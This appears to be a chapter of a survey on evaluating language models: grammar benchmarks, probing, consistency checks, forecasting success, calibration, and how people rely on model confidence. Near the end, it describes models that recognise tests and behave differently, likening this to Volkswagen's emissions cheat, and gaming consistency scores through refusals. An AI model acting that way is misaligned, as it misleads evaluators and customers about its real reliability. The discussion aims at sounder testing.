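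A high score on one of the 67 sets shows that a model is sensitive to the contrast in sentences like those in the set. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences that are implausible and vary little in structure. Warstadt and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair when the sentences are implausible, because a sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" is no odder than its ungrammatical partner. The lack of variety is a bigger problem, because a thousand sentences from one template are almost the same sentence with different words. Passing them all is weak evidence of how a model handles the same rule in a longer or more complicated sentence.

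### Beyond English

Real sentences are more varied than sentences from templates. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences from treebanks, which are collections of texts that linguists have annotated with the grammar of each sentence. A program changed verbs so that they no longer agreed with their subjects in number, person or gender. This produced more than 128,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 101 languages.

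The program also had to make sure that the altered sentences were wrong. In the Turkish treebanks, a plural subject that comes before its verb takes a plural verb only 16% of the time. A model that prefers the singular verb there isn't making a mistake, so the program left such cases out.

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. The largest versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 in the study did best, both averaging 90.2%. Llama 3 scored 97.8% on the 10% of languages most common on the web, but only 81.1% on the least common 60%. In 14 languages, small models each trained on a single language did significantly better than all the large ones. An English speaker's experience with a model is therefore weak evidence of how well it writes a less common language.

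*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP fairly simple, since even the small single-language models average 95.8% on European languages. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,866 pairs in 33 languages to test a rarer part of grammar, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative or something similar nearby. "She does not drink milk anymore" is standard English, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. On the 28 languages that both tests cover, six models averaged 89.7% on BLiMPPI and 94.4% on MultiBLiMP. The strongest model did equally well on both, but the weakest scored 11 points lower on BLiMPPI, so an easy test can make a model look closer to the best ones than it is.

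### Right and wrong for other reasons

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, a notion that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes from psychological testing. Minimal pairs are supposed to measure knowledge of grammar, but a model can get a pair right or wrong for other reasons.

Models can solve some test pairs just because certain word sequences are common. Güven and colleagues found that a 5-gram model, which only records which words tend to occur close together, could solve about two thirds of their pairs. These pairs are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything more. Multilingual language models averaged 94.5% on them and 87.7% on the rest. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest version of Gemma 3 but only 2.8 for the largest, which suggests that the larger model depends much less on familiar word sequences. Güven and colleagues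 recommend reporting a 5-gram model's score on every test of this kind, so that readers can see how much of a language model's score is easy to get.

The way a model splits words into tokens can make it fail a grammar test. Jumelet and colleagues found that models were more likely to get a pair of sentences wrong when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one. A word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an extra token may lower it even if the grammar is right. Some very low scores may also have causes other than a lack of linguistic competence. *Copy First, Translate Later* reports scores as low as 17% on some constructions in a Japanese test. Choosing at random would score about 50%, so something must have steered these models towards the wrong sentence.

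Sometimes the pair itself is faulty. Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to check samples of their pairs, and in 9.6% of judgements the speakers reported that a pair lacked the intended contrast. The rate was 30% in English, where many words have several uses. For example, deleting "not" from "She would not eat any cake" leaves a grammatical sentence. These rates don't apply to the whole test, because two thirds of a typical sample were pairs that models had got most clearly right or most clearly wrong. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

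A model may also have seen the test during training. Treebanks are public, so the training data may include the grammatical sentence of a pair but not the altered one, and the model could then get the pair right from memory. Sentences generated from templates avoid this problem only until someone publishes them, and BLiMP has been public since 2019. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian test made from real texts, decontaminates its data by removing items that models are likely to have seen. This is hard when a model's training data are secret. Writing new items and keeping them private is safer, but other researchers then can't check them.

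Testers can look for some of these problems by comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standards from psychology. Convergent validity requires scores on different tests of the same ability to rise and fall together, and discriminant validity requires them to be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. A verb agreement test would be measuring the wrong thing if a model's scores on it were more closely related to the number of tokens in the verbs than to the model's scores on other agreement tests.

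A test can also cover less than its name suggests. MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, so it would be a poor measure of grammar in general, however accurate it is. Even BLiMP is incomplete, because Warstadt and colleagues included only contrasts they could show with two sentences of equal length, and linguists have no agreed list of the core rules of English.

### Reading a model's internal state

The Holmes benchmark tests linguistic competence by examining the lists of numbers a model computes to represent a sentence's words and their context, rather than by comparing sentence probabilities. Testers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from these numbers, such as whether its subject is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the numbers contain that information.

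Holmes also covers more of language than minimal-pair tests usually do. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes a shortened version of Holmes with nearly 200 data sets for 66 tasks, which range from word forms to the links between sentences. According to *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), models with higher Holmes scores for word forms tend to do better on reasoning. Stronger models may just be better at both, so this doesn't mean that one ability produces the other.

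Probing can show when the format of a test has caused a failure. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested small Llama and Qwen models on existing sets of minimal pairs. On syntax, the models scored 97% when a probe read their internal states, but 56.1%, hardly more than chance, when they were shown both sentences and asked which was better.

The effect of training a model for chat also depends on the test. In He and colleagues' study, chat training improved the models' answers to questions about grammar but made little difference to the probe results. Jumelet and colleagues compared sentence probabilities and found that the chat versions did worse, with Gemma 3 dropping from 90.2% to 85.8%. Most people use the chat version, so a score for the original version may not apply to the model they use.

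He and colleagues suggest that probing could serve as a reliable standard for competence. This seems too generous, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers also trained probes on random numbers in place of the model's internal states, and lowered the score if those probes did well. This helps to catch a probe that has exploited a quirk of the test sentences, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe finds.

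### Relations between answers

Software engineers often test a program by changing its input in ways that should have a known effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts this idea for language in a method called CheckList. Testers draw up a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. They then write test cases for as many cells as they can. The table shows the three types with failure rates for Google's sentiment analysis service, which rated texts as positive, negative or neutral.

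| Type of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 90.4% |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replace one place name in a tweet with another | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change that should push the result one way, if at all | Add "You are lame." to a tweet, which should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

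These tests can distinguish systems that score similarly on a benchmark. BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, were both adapted for the task and scored 92.7% and 94.8% on the standard test. On sentences like the one about the plane, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The standard test presumably contained too few of these sentences for the difference to show.

CheckList also helped the team behind one commercial service find new faults in a system it had already tested extensively. In a separate study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it, and found almost three times as many faults. The failure rates come from systems of 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how often current models fail.

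Invariance and directional tests don't need an answer key, so testers can run them on any collection of texts. But passing them proves little on its own, because a program that called every tweet neutral would never change its answer and so would pass them all. That program would fail Ribeiro and colleagues' simple cases with known answers.

### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Tests that need no answer key are most useful when nobody has the answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the principle in general form. Suppose that whenever some questions x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, the true answers must stand in a relation Q. For a model f, the test is then whether

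P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If the questions satisfy P but the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one answer is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

Fluri and colleagues tested consistency in chess, where programs play far better than the people who might check them. Without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board does not affect either side's chances, so a program should rate both positions the same. They gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. After a rotation or reflection, its rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5, an error a beginner could recognise, in 0.09%.

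GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were also asked to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. The table shows how often their forecasts broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A world record for the 100 metres can't get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
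| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), where P(A | B) is the chance of A if B happens. Random variation explained less than a fifth of the large violations in the rewording test. Both models are old, so these rates aren't reliable estimates for current ones. But GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule than on the simpler rules, and Fluri and colleagues think more complicated checks could keep finding errors as models get better.

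A model's decisions can also be inconsistent. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether each of 1,560 suspects should get bail based on their records. In 78 cases, it refused bail for the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. Hardly anyone would defend both decisions, even though lawyers might disagree about whether a particular suspect should get bail.

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass such checks and still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would be useless but would still obey the first two rules and Bayes' rule.

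Improving a model's score on one check may not make it more consistent in general. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations in the rewording test rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule didn't change significantly. If developers train a model to pass a particular check, testers will need other checks to find out whether its judgement has improved.

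### Changing a model's internal state

All these tests have difficulty distinguishing a model that follows a rule from one that relies on a cue that usually gives the same result. In English, for example, a verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the chicken crosses the road" and "the chickens cross the road". The subject is often the noun just before the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write most sentences correctly. But in "The label on the bottles is torn", it would write "are" instead of "is". A behavioural test would expose this only if the tester had thought to include enough sentences of this kind.

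*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) proposes a method, CALM, that tests linguistic competence directly by changing a model's internal state. If a tester changes the model's representation of the subject from plural to singular, a competent model should switch the verb from "cross" to "crosses". If she changes its representation of something irrelevant, such as whether a phrase like "a genus of apes" follows the subject, the verb should stay the same.

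To turn this into a score, testers write down a causal model of the task, which states what the answer depends on. For verb agreement, it would have an arrow from the subject's number to the verb form and none from the extra phrase. Competence is then the expected agreement between the language model and this causal model when testers alter the properties:

C = E[ S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) ) ]

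Here x is an input, and do(z) means setting its properties to the values z by intervention. M is the language model's answer after the intervention, G is the answer that follows from the causal model, and S measures how similar the two are, from 0 to 1. E is the average over inputs and settings. A language model scores 1 if it responds correctly to every relevant change and ignores every irrelevant one.

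Davies and colleagues train a probe to detect a property in the model's internal numbers. They then adjust the numbers slightly until the probe detects something different, and let the model complete its calculation with the altered numbers. This tests more than Holmes does, because the answer changes only if the model was using those numbers.

### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

Davies and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on 14 tasks about word meanings, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence. For example, "device" is the right answer for the gap in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". Each task depends on one relation between words, such as "is a kind of", "is part of" or "is used for". The researchers treated that relation as determining the answer and the other 13 as irrelevant. A competent model should change its answer when they remove the relevant relation from its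 internal state, and keep it when they remove any of the others.

BERT had an average competence of 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. A model whose answers changed after every intervention would score 1/14, or about 0.071. The two models were equally accurate, at about 31%, but BERT scored higher on competence in 12 of the 14 tasks. Differences in competence between the models tended to go with differences in accuracy, but with only 14 tasks this could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

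Davies and colleagues conclude that both models are partly competent but also rely on irrelevant associations, which could explain why small changes in wording often disrupt their output. The scores are hard to interpret, however, because interventions too weak to have any effect can also produce a high score. If all 14 interventions count equally, which would explain the baseline of 1/14, a model that none of them affected would score 13/14, or about 0.93.

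On the same assumption, BERT kept only about 33% to 41% of its answers after an irrelevant change. The model may have relied heavily on irrelevant relations, or the interventions may have damaged more than they were meant to. Davies and colleagues mention later work which found that, in every method it examined, interventions that changed the intended property more completely also disturbed other properties more. The 14 relations also overlap in meaning. Something made of bark is probably a kind of plant, so removing one relation could reasonably affect an answer that depends on another.

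BERT has 110 million parameters, the numbers set during training, and RoBERTa has 125 million, while many current models have billions. Davies and colleagues chose BERT and RoBERTa because researchers already knew them well. They expect the method to work on much larger models but leave testing this to future research. A study by He and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, but the researchers only read the models' internal states and didn't alter them.

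Access is another obstacle besides size. A tester needs access to a model's internal numbers to change them, and for ChatGPT or Claude, only the company that makes the model and anyone it authorizes have that access.

### A test of one word

Suppose an insurer wants a model to apply rules that contain "unless". A typical item might read, "The alarm sounds unless the door is shut. The door is shut. Does the alarm sound?" The tester writes 40 items, words each in five ways, and gives the model every wording five times, for a total of 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 answers. An item passes only if all 25 of its answers are right.

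This is a strict standard. If a model gets each answer right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, an item has a 78% chance of passing (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78), so about 31 of the 40 items will pass. A model that is right 99.9% of the time will pass about 39.

Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. Let p be the share of all relevant cases that would fail this test. If the 40 items are a random sample of those cases, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

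p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

A model that passes all 40 items could still fail up to about 7% of cases. If it had failed one of the 40, the limit would be about 11%.

The 25 answers to one item all concern the same alarm and the same door, so they provide little evidence of how the model handles rules with two exceptions in general. Counting all 1,000 answers as separate tests would therefore make the limit too low, at 0.3%. More runs and wordings make the verdict on each item more reliable, but only more items can lower the 7% limit. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 items, and the model would have to pass them all.

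The limit also depends on how she chose the items. If she made up 40 short sentences about doors and alarms, the result applies to sentences of that kind. The insurer's policies may contain 60-word sentences with "unless" in the middle and a "not" on either side. She should therefore draw the 40 rules at random from the policies and write the questions to fit them. She should also keep the questions private so that later versions of the model can't learn them in training.

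A few controls would help her interpret the result. The right answer should be "yes" for half of the items, so that a bias towards "yes" doesn't raise the score. She could also replace "unless" with "if" in each item, which reverses the right answer in the example about the alarm. If the model gives the same answer to both versions, the change of word isn't affecting its answer. When the model fails an item, she could ask it to explain what the rule requires instead of answering "yes" or "no". A correct explanation would suggest that the answer format caused at least part of the failure. The insurer would still have a problem if its software needs a "yes" or "no", but it might be able to solve it by changing the question rather than the model.

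## How test results can guide trust

Suppose the insurer's model passes all 40 of its "unless" questions. This result helps a claims clerk only if it predicts how the model will do on the claims she handles and still applies to the version she is using. She must also receive it in a form that changes what she does, such as a list of which answers to check.

### Why an average score predicts so little

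An average score depends on the questions as well as the model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes each task as having its own probability of success for a given agent, so changing the mix of tasks can change the score even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of simple claims and 50% of complicated ones. If a test has four simple claims for every complicated one, the model will score 86%. But if 70% of a clerk's claims are complicated, it will succeed on only 63.5% of them overall.

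An average score also doesn't show which questions a model is more likely to get right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from an American school mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that figure has to expect the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

A more useful forecast would give each question its own probability. It could come from a tester who has studied the model or from the model itself, and the same measures apply to both.

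### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model gives five answers and states its confidence in each.

| Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Right |
| B | 90% | Right |
| C | 85% | Wrong |
| D | 60% | Right |
| E | 40% | Wrong |

To calculate *calibration error*, a tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. If group b has n_b of the N answers, average confidence c_b and success rate y_b, then

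calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) |c_b − y_b|

Answers A, B and C have an average confidence of 90%, but only two of the three are right, a gap of about 23 percentage points. D and E average 50% and one of them is right, so their gap is zero. The calibration error is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0 = 0.14.

The usual measure of *discrimination* is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The three right answers and two wrong ones form six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

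The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the five answers it is 0.211, and lower is better. Most of it comes from C, which was wrong at 85% confidence.

A model that assigned 60% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of zero, because three of the five answers are right. But its Brier score would be worse, at 0.24, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Halving every confidence in the table would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 5/6, because the answers would stay in the same order.

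The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the forecaster states c, the expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when c equals q, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by overstating or understating the chance.

### Putting tasks and models on the same scales

Lexin Zhou, whose 2024 study found that models make mistakes even on the easiest questions, later led a larger team that developed ADeLe, a method meant to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. The method, described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two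 measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate figure gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

In a classic psychological test, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

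GPT-4o used the written criteria to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and their agreed ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. This suggests that the people and GPT-4o applied the scales in much the same way, but it doesn't prove that the scales measure distinct abilities.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions where that demand is the highest and plot the model's success rate at each level. They fit a falling S-shaped curve, which can be written as

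P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − a)))

where d is the level of demand and k sets how steeply success declines. The ability a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, a is 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It got 62% of the questions used for that estimate right. Repeating the hardest questions many times would push this average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. An ability can therefore carry over to a different mix of questions in a way that an average score can't.

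One can then compare a model's abilities with the demands of a new task. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a small program on each model's past results. The program uses a question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

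### How good the forecasts are

The researchers tested these forecasts on 15 models, first with new questions from tasks the program had already seen, then new tasks, and finally new benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama to predict success from the text of the question. The averages below give more weight to more accurate models.

| What was new | AUROC, demand ratings | Calibration error, demand ratings | AUROC, trained Llama | Calibration error, trained Llama |
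|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.840 | 0.043 |
| Tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| Benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On an unfamiliar benchmark, the demand ratings rank a success above a failure about three times in four. That would help someone decide which tasks to give a model, but many failures would still be unexpected. Calibration holds up better, so the method can estimate how many answers in a large batch will be right even when it can't reliably tell which ones. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the co-authors, calls the gain in AUROC over the trained Llama modest and the gain in calibration more important.

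Forecasts were sometimes worse for stronger models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for o1, a more accurate reasoning model from OpenAI. Zhou and colleagues think the main reasons are that the collection has too few very hard questions and covers too few combinations of demands. Current models are stronger still, so the same questions would probably reveal even less about where they fail.

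Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will do on new tasks. In the 2025 version of the study, however, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks, and the AUROC for new tasks is 0.85. AUROC measures how well forecasts rank successes above failures, not the share of forecasts that are right. For example, o1 got 84% of the questions right, so a forecaster who always predicted success for it would be right 84% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

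Inconsistency also limits what anyone can predict from a test. The two systems described earlier each succeeded in 60% of their attempts at ten tasks. System A always solved the same six, so a tester who knew enough about the tasks could predict every result. If system B has a 60% chance on each task, knowing more about the tasks would not help the tester predict which attempts will succeed.

This also affects programs that watch an agent and warn when it is about to fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that, on a set of software repairs, a program predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.841 using only fixed properties of the task, before the agent had begun. Many programs that watch the agent do no better. A good score may therefore only mean that the program recognises hard tasks, which is of little use to someone who has already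 assigned the task and wants to know if this attempt is going wrong.

### Other ways to forecast success

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether an agent will succeed on programming tasks it has not yet attempted. It uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) estimates difficulty from task descriptions, using results from 497 combinations of models and supporting software on 5,230 tasks. Each combination attempted a task only 1.2 times on average, so the data rarely show whether an agent that failed a task would always fail it or was unlucky.

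The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 scales, argues that methods that compare many models give unstable results because the models keep changing. In 2023, one study of this kind found three underlying abilities in language models and another found only one. A model's score on the 18 scales depends on its own results, so it doesn't change when other models are released.

The clerk can't run thousands of questions through a model or rate her claims on 18 scales, though her employer or the model's supplier might. The questions in the collection are written and mostly have definite answers, so even a good forecast based on them may not apply to a long conversation in which a customer keeps changing his request.

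### What models know and what people think they know

A forecast of whether an answer is right would be easier to use if it came with the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could not see the model's probabilities.

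GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". The table shows the AUROC when participants saw ordinary explanations.

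| Model | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the models' probabilities contained useful information. People's confidence was also less well calibrated than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models. The study may exaggerate this overconfidence because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected a typical level of accuracy would have been too confident for that reason alone.

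In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. People were more confident in answers that sounded more sure. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at recognising right answers.

The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This simulation used answers already collected, so nobody took part in a session where the wording was consistently informative. People in such a session might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

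But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because a warning doesn't supply a better answer. In these experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the specialised knowledge to correct the model.

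Confidence is more useful to someone who can check. If checking costs k, a mistake costs L and the chance that the answer is right is c, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − c)L > k, or c < 1 − k/L

If checking an answer takes five minutes and a mistake wastes an hour, the clerk should check every answer with a confidence below about 92%. This assumes that checking always finds the mistake and that the model's confidence is well calibrated. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, she would skip checks she should make.

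### Whether uncertainty words track confidence

If people respond to phrases like "I am not sure", a model should use them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. A model only had to attach roughly the same confidence to a word like "probably" each time, even if people use the word differently.

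One study estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If three of ten did, the confidence was 70%. The study then averaged the confidence over all sentences containing a particular expression. This method treats consistency as confidence, so a model that always repeats the same mistake counts as completely confident.

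Within one set of questions, the average confidence behind an expression predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. Between different sets, the error rose to 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A person who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject would therefore interpret it much less accurately on another.

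The confidence behind the expressions also differed little. Most models seemed to rank the expressions in a similar order on different sets of questions, but much of this similarity came from sentences with no expression of doubt. When the researchers left those sentences out, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The correlation hardly changed for one small Qwen model.

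A user can therefore learn more from whether an answer contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains. She has some reason to check an answer with "perhaps" in it before one without a hedge, but little reason to treat "perhaps" and "probably" very differently. The models had instructions to hedge when uncertain, so a missing hedge may mean less in an ordinary chat. Companies could also have software choose the phrase based on the model's measured confidence, which is closer to what Steyvers and colleagues simulated.

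### What happens when people learn about a model's limits

General warnings have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people treat false answers. In one, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

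A warning that makes users rely on a model less may not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. She accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects eight right ones. If a warning lowers both rates to 70%, she accepts 14 wrong answers but rejects 24 right ones.

Now suppose she reads a notice that the model is weak on dates, and that 15 of the 20 errors are among 25 answers about dates. If she checks those 25 successfully and accepts 90% of the rest, she accepts about five wrong answers and rejects seven right ones. A description like this works because she can use it to decide which answers to check.

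An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review includes, supports this approach. In three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people notice errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Bo and colleagues instead tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain parts, and advice that only implied the answer. These reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Kim and colleagues also note that only some kinds of information about uncertainty have helped.

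Disclosing a model's accuracy score may increase people's reliance on it, as it did in several earlier studies of decision-making with AI that Chen and colleagues cite. This helps someone who had underestimated the system. But if she learns only that a model is right 90% of the time, she may trust it more on its weak subjects as well as its strong ones.

People can also learn about a model's limits by seeing its mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI system to make diagrams. They set the error rate at 10%, 30% or 50% and placed the errors on easier or harder diagrams. People used the system less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, wrong answers to easy questions seemed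 to lower people's opinion of a model a lot. Both results may be right, because people can lower their opinion of a system and still use it as much.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that most experiments measure whether people accepted an answer, not whether they doubted or checked it. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring doubt or checking, since in one shopping experiment, people who searched with a language model enjoyed it more even when their decisions were less accurate.

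A test of the model alone can also overestimate what people will achieve with it. In a medical study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used leading models identified the relevant condition less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual sources. Even an accurate forecast of the models' answers would have predicted the participants' decisions poorly.

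### Outdated results

The 18-scale study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Its first version was a year old by then, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers had since released much more powerful models. The method can be reused, but users can learn little about GPT-4o's successors from its profile.

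An update can make a result out of date overnight, as the changes to GPT-4o showed. The insurer could repeat its 40 questions after each one. If the new version fails 5% of such cases, the chance that at least one of the 40 reveals it is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing a failure is only about 33%. A quick repeat of the test can therefore reveal a serious decline but will usually miss a small one.

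A test result can also become outdated even when the model stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents over time because databases, tools and data formats change around them.

### Scores as targets and models that recognise tests

Once customers choose models by a score, developers have a reason to raise it by any means. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability measures without fixing the causes of failure could create a false sense of security. Outcome consistency is easy to raise in this way. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each of ten tasks, which gives it an outcome consistency score of 0. If the developer makes it refuse five tasks, those five always fail and count as perfectly consistent. The overall score rises to 0.5, but the success rate falls from 50% to 25%, which customers would see if accuracy were published beside consistency.

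A model might also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. The designers intended that deception, but a model could learn something similar without anyone planning it, if its training rewards behaviour in situations that resemble tests. Its test score would then be misleading about how it behaves elsewhere.

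An agent may need little skill to recognise a test. In the audit of GAIA described earlier, some file names identified the benchmark, though that doesn't show that any agent changed its behaviour as a result.

Making tests look like ordinary work reduces the risk. The insurer could take questions from real claims, keep their usual format, and mix them with the day's other requests. It could also have staff check a random sample of live answers and compare the error rate with the test's. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, although it might only mean that live claims are harder. Rating the difficulty of both sets would help rule that out.

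### How much reliability is enough

The required level depends on how many errors people will catch before they do harm. Let r be the model's success rate and d the share of its errors that a human checker catches. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

(1 − r)(1 − d)

If the insurer can accept an error in at most 1% of cases, the model needs a success rate of at least 1 − 0.01/(1 − d).

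| Share of errors caught | Success rate required |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 20% | 98.75% |
| None | 99% |

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. In their example, a person may find an agent helpful even if it fails one task in ten without any pattern, but the same agent would be unacceptable as a replacement for that person.

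The table also shows that a careless check barely lowers the required success rate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted about 80% of wrong answers that came with an explanation. A checker who caught only the other 20% would lower the required rate from 99% to 98.75%. Those participants were not trained reviewers, and the questions were hard, but a company should measure how many errors its staff catch before it relies on their checks as a safeguard.

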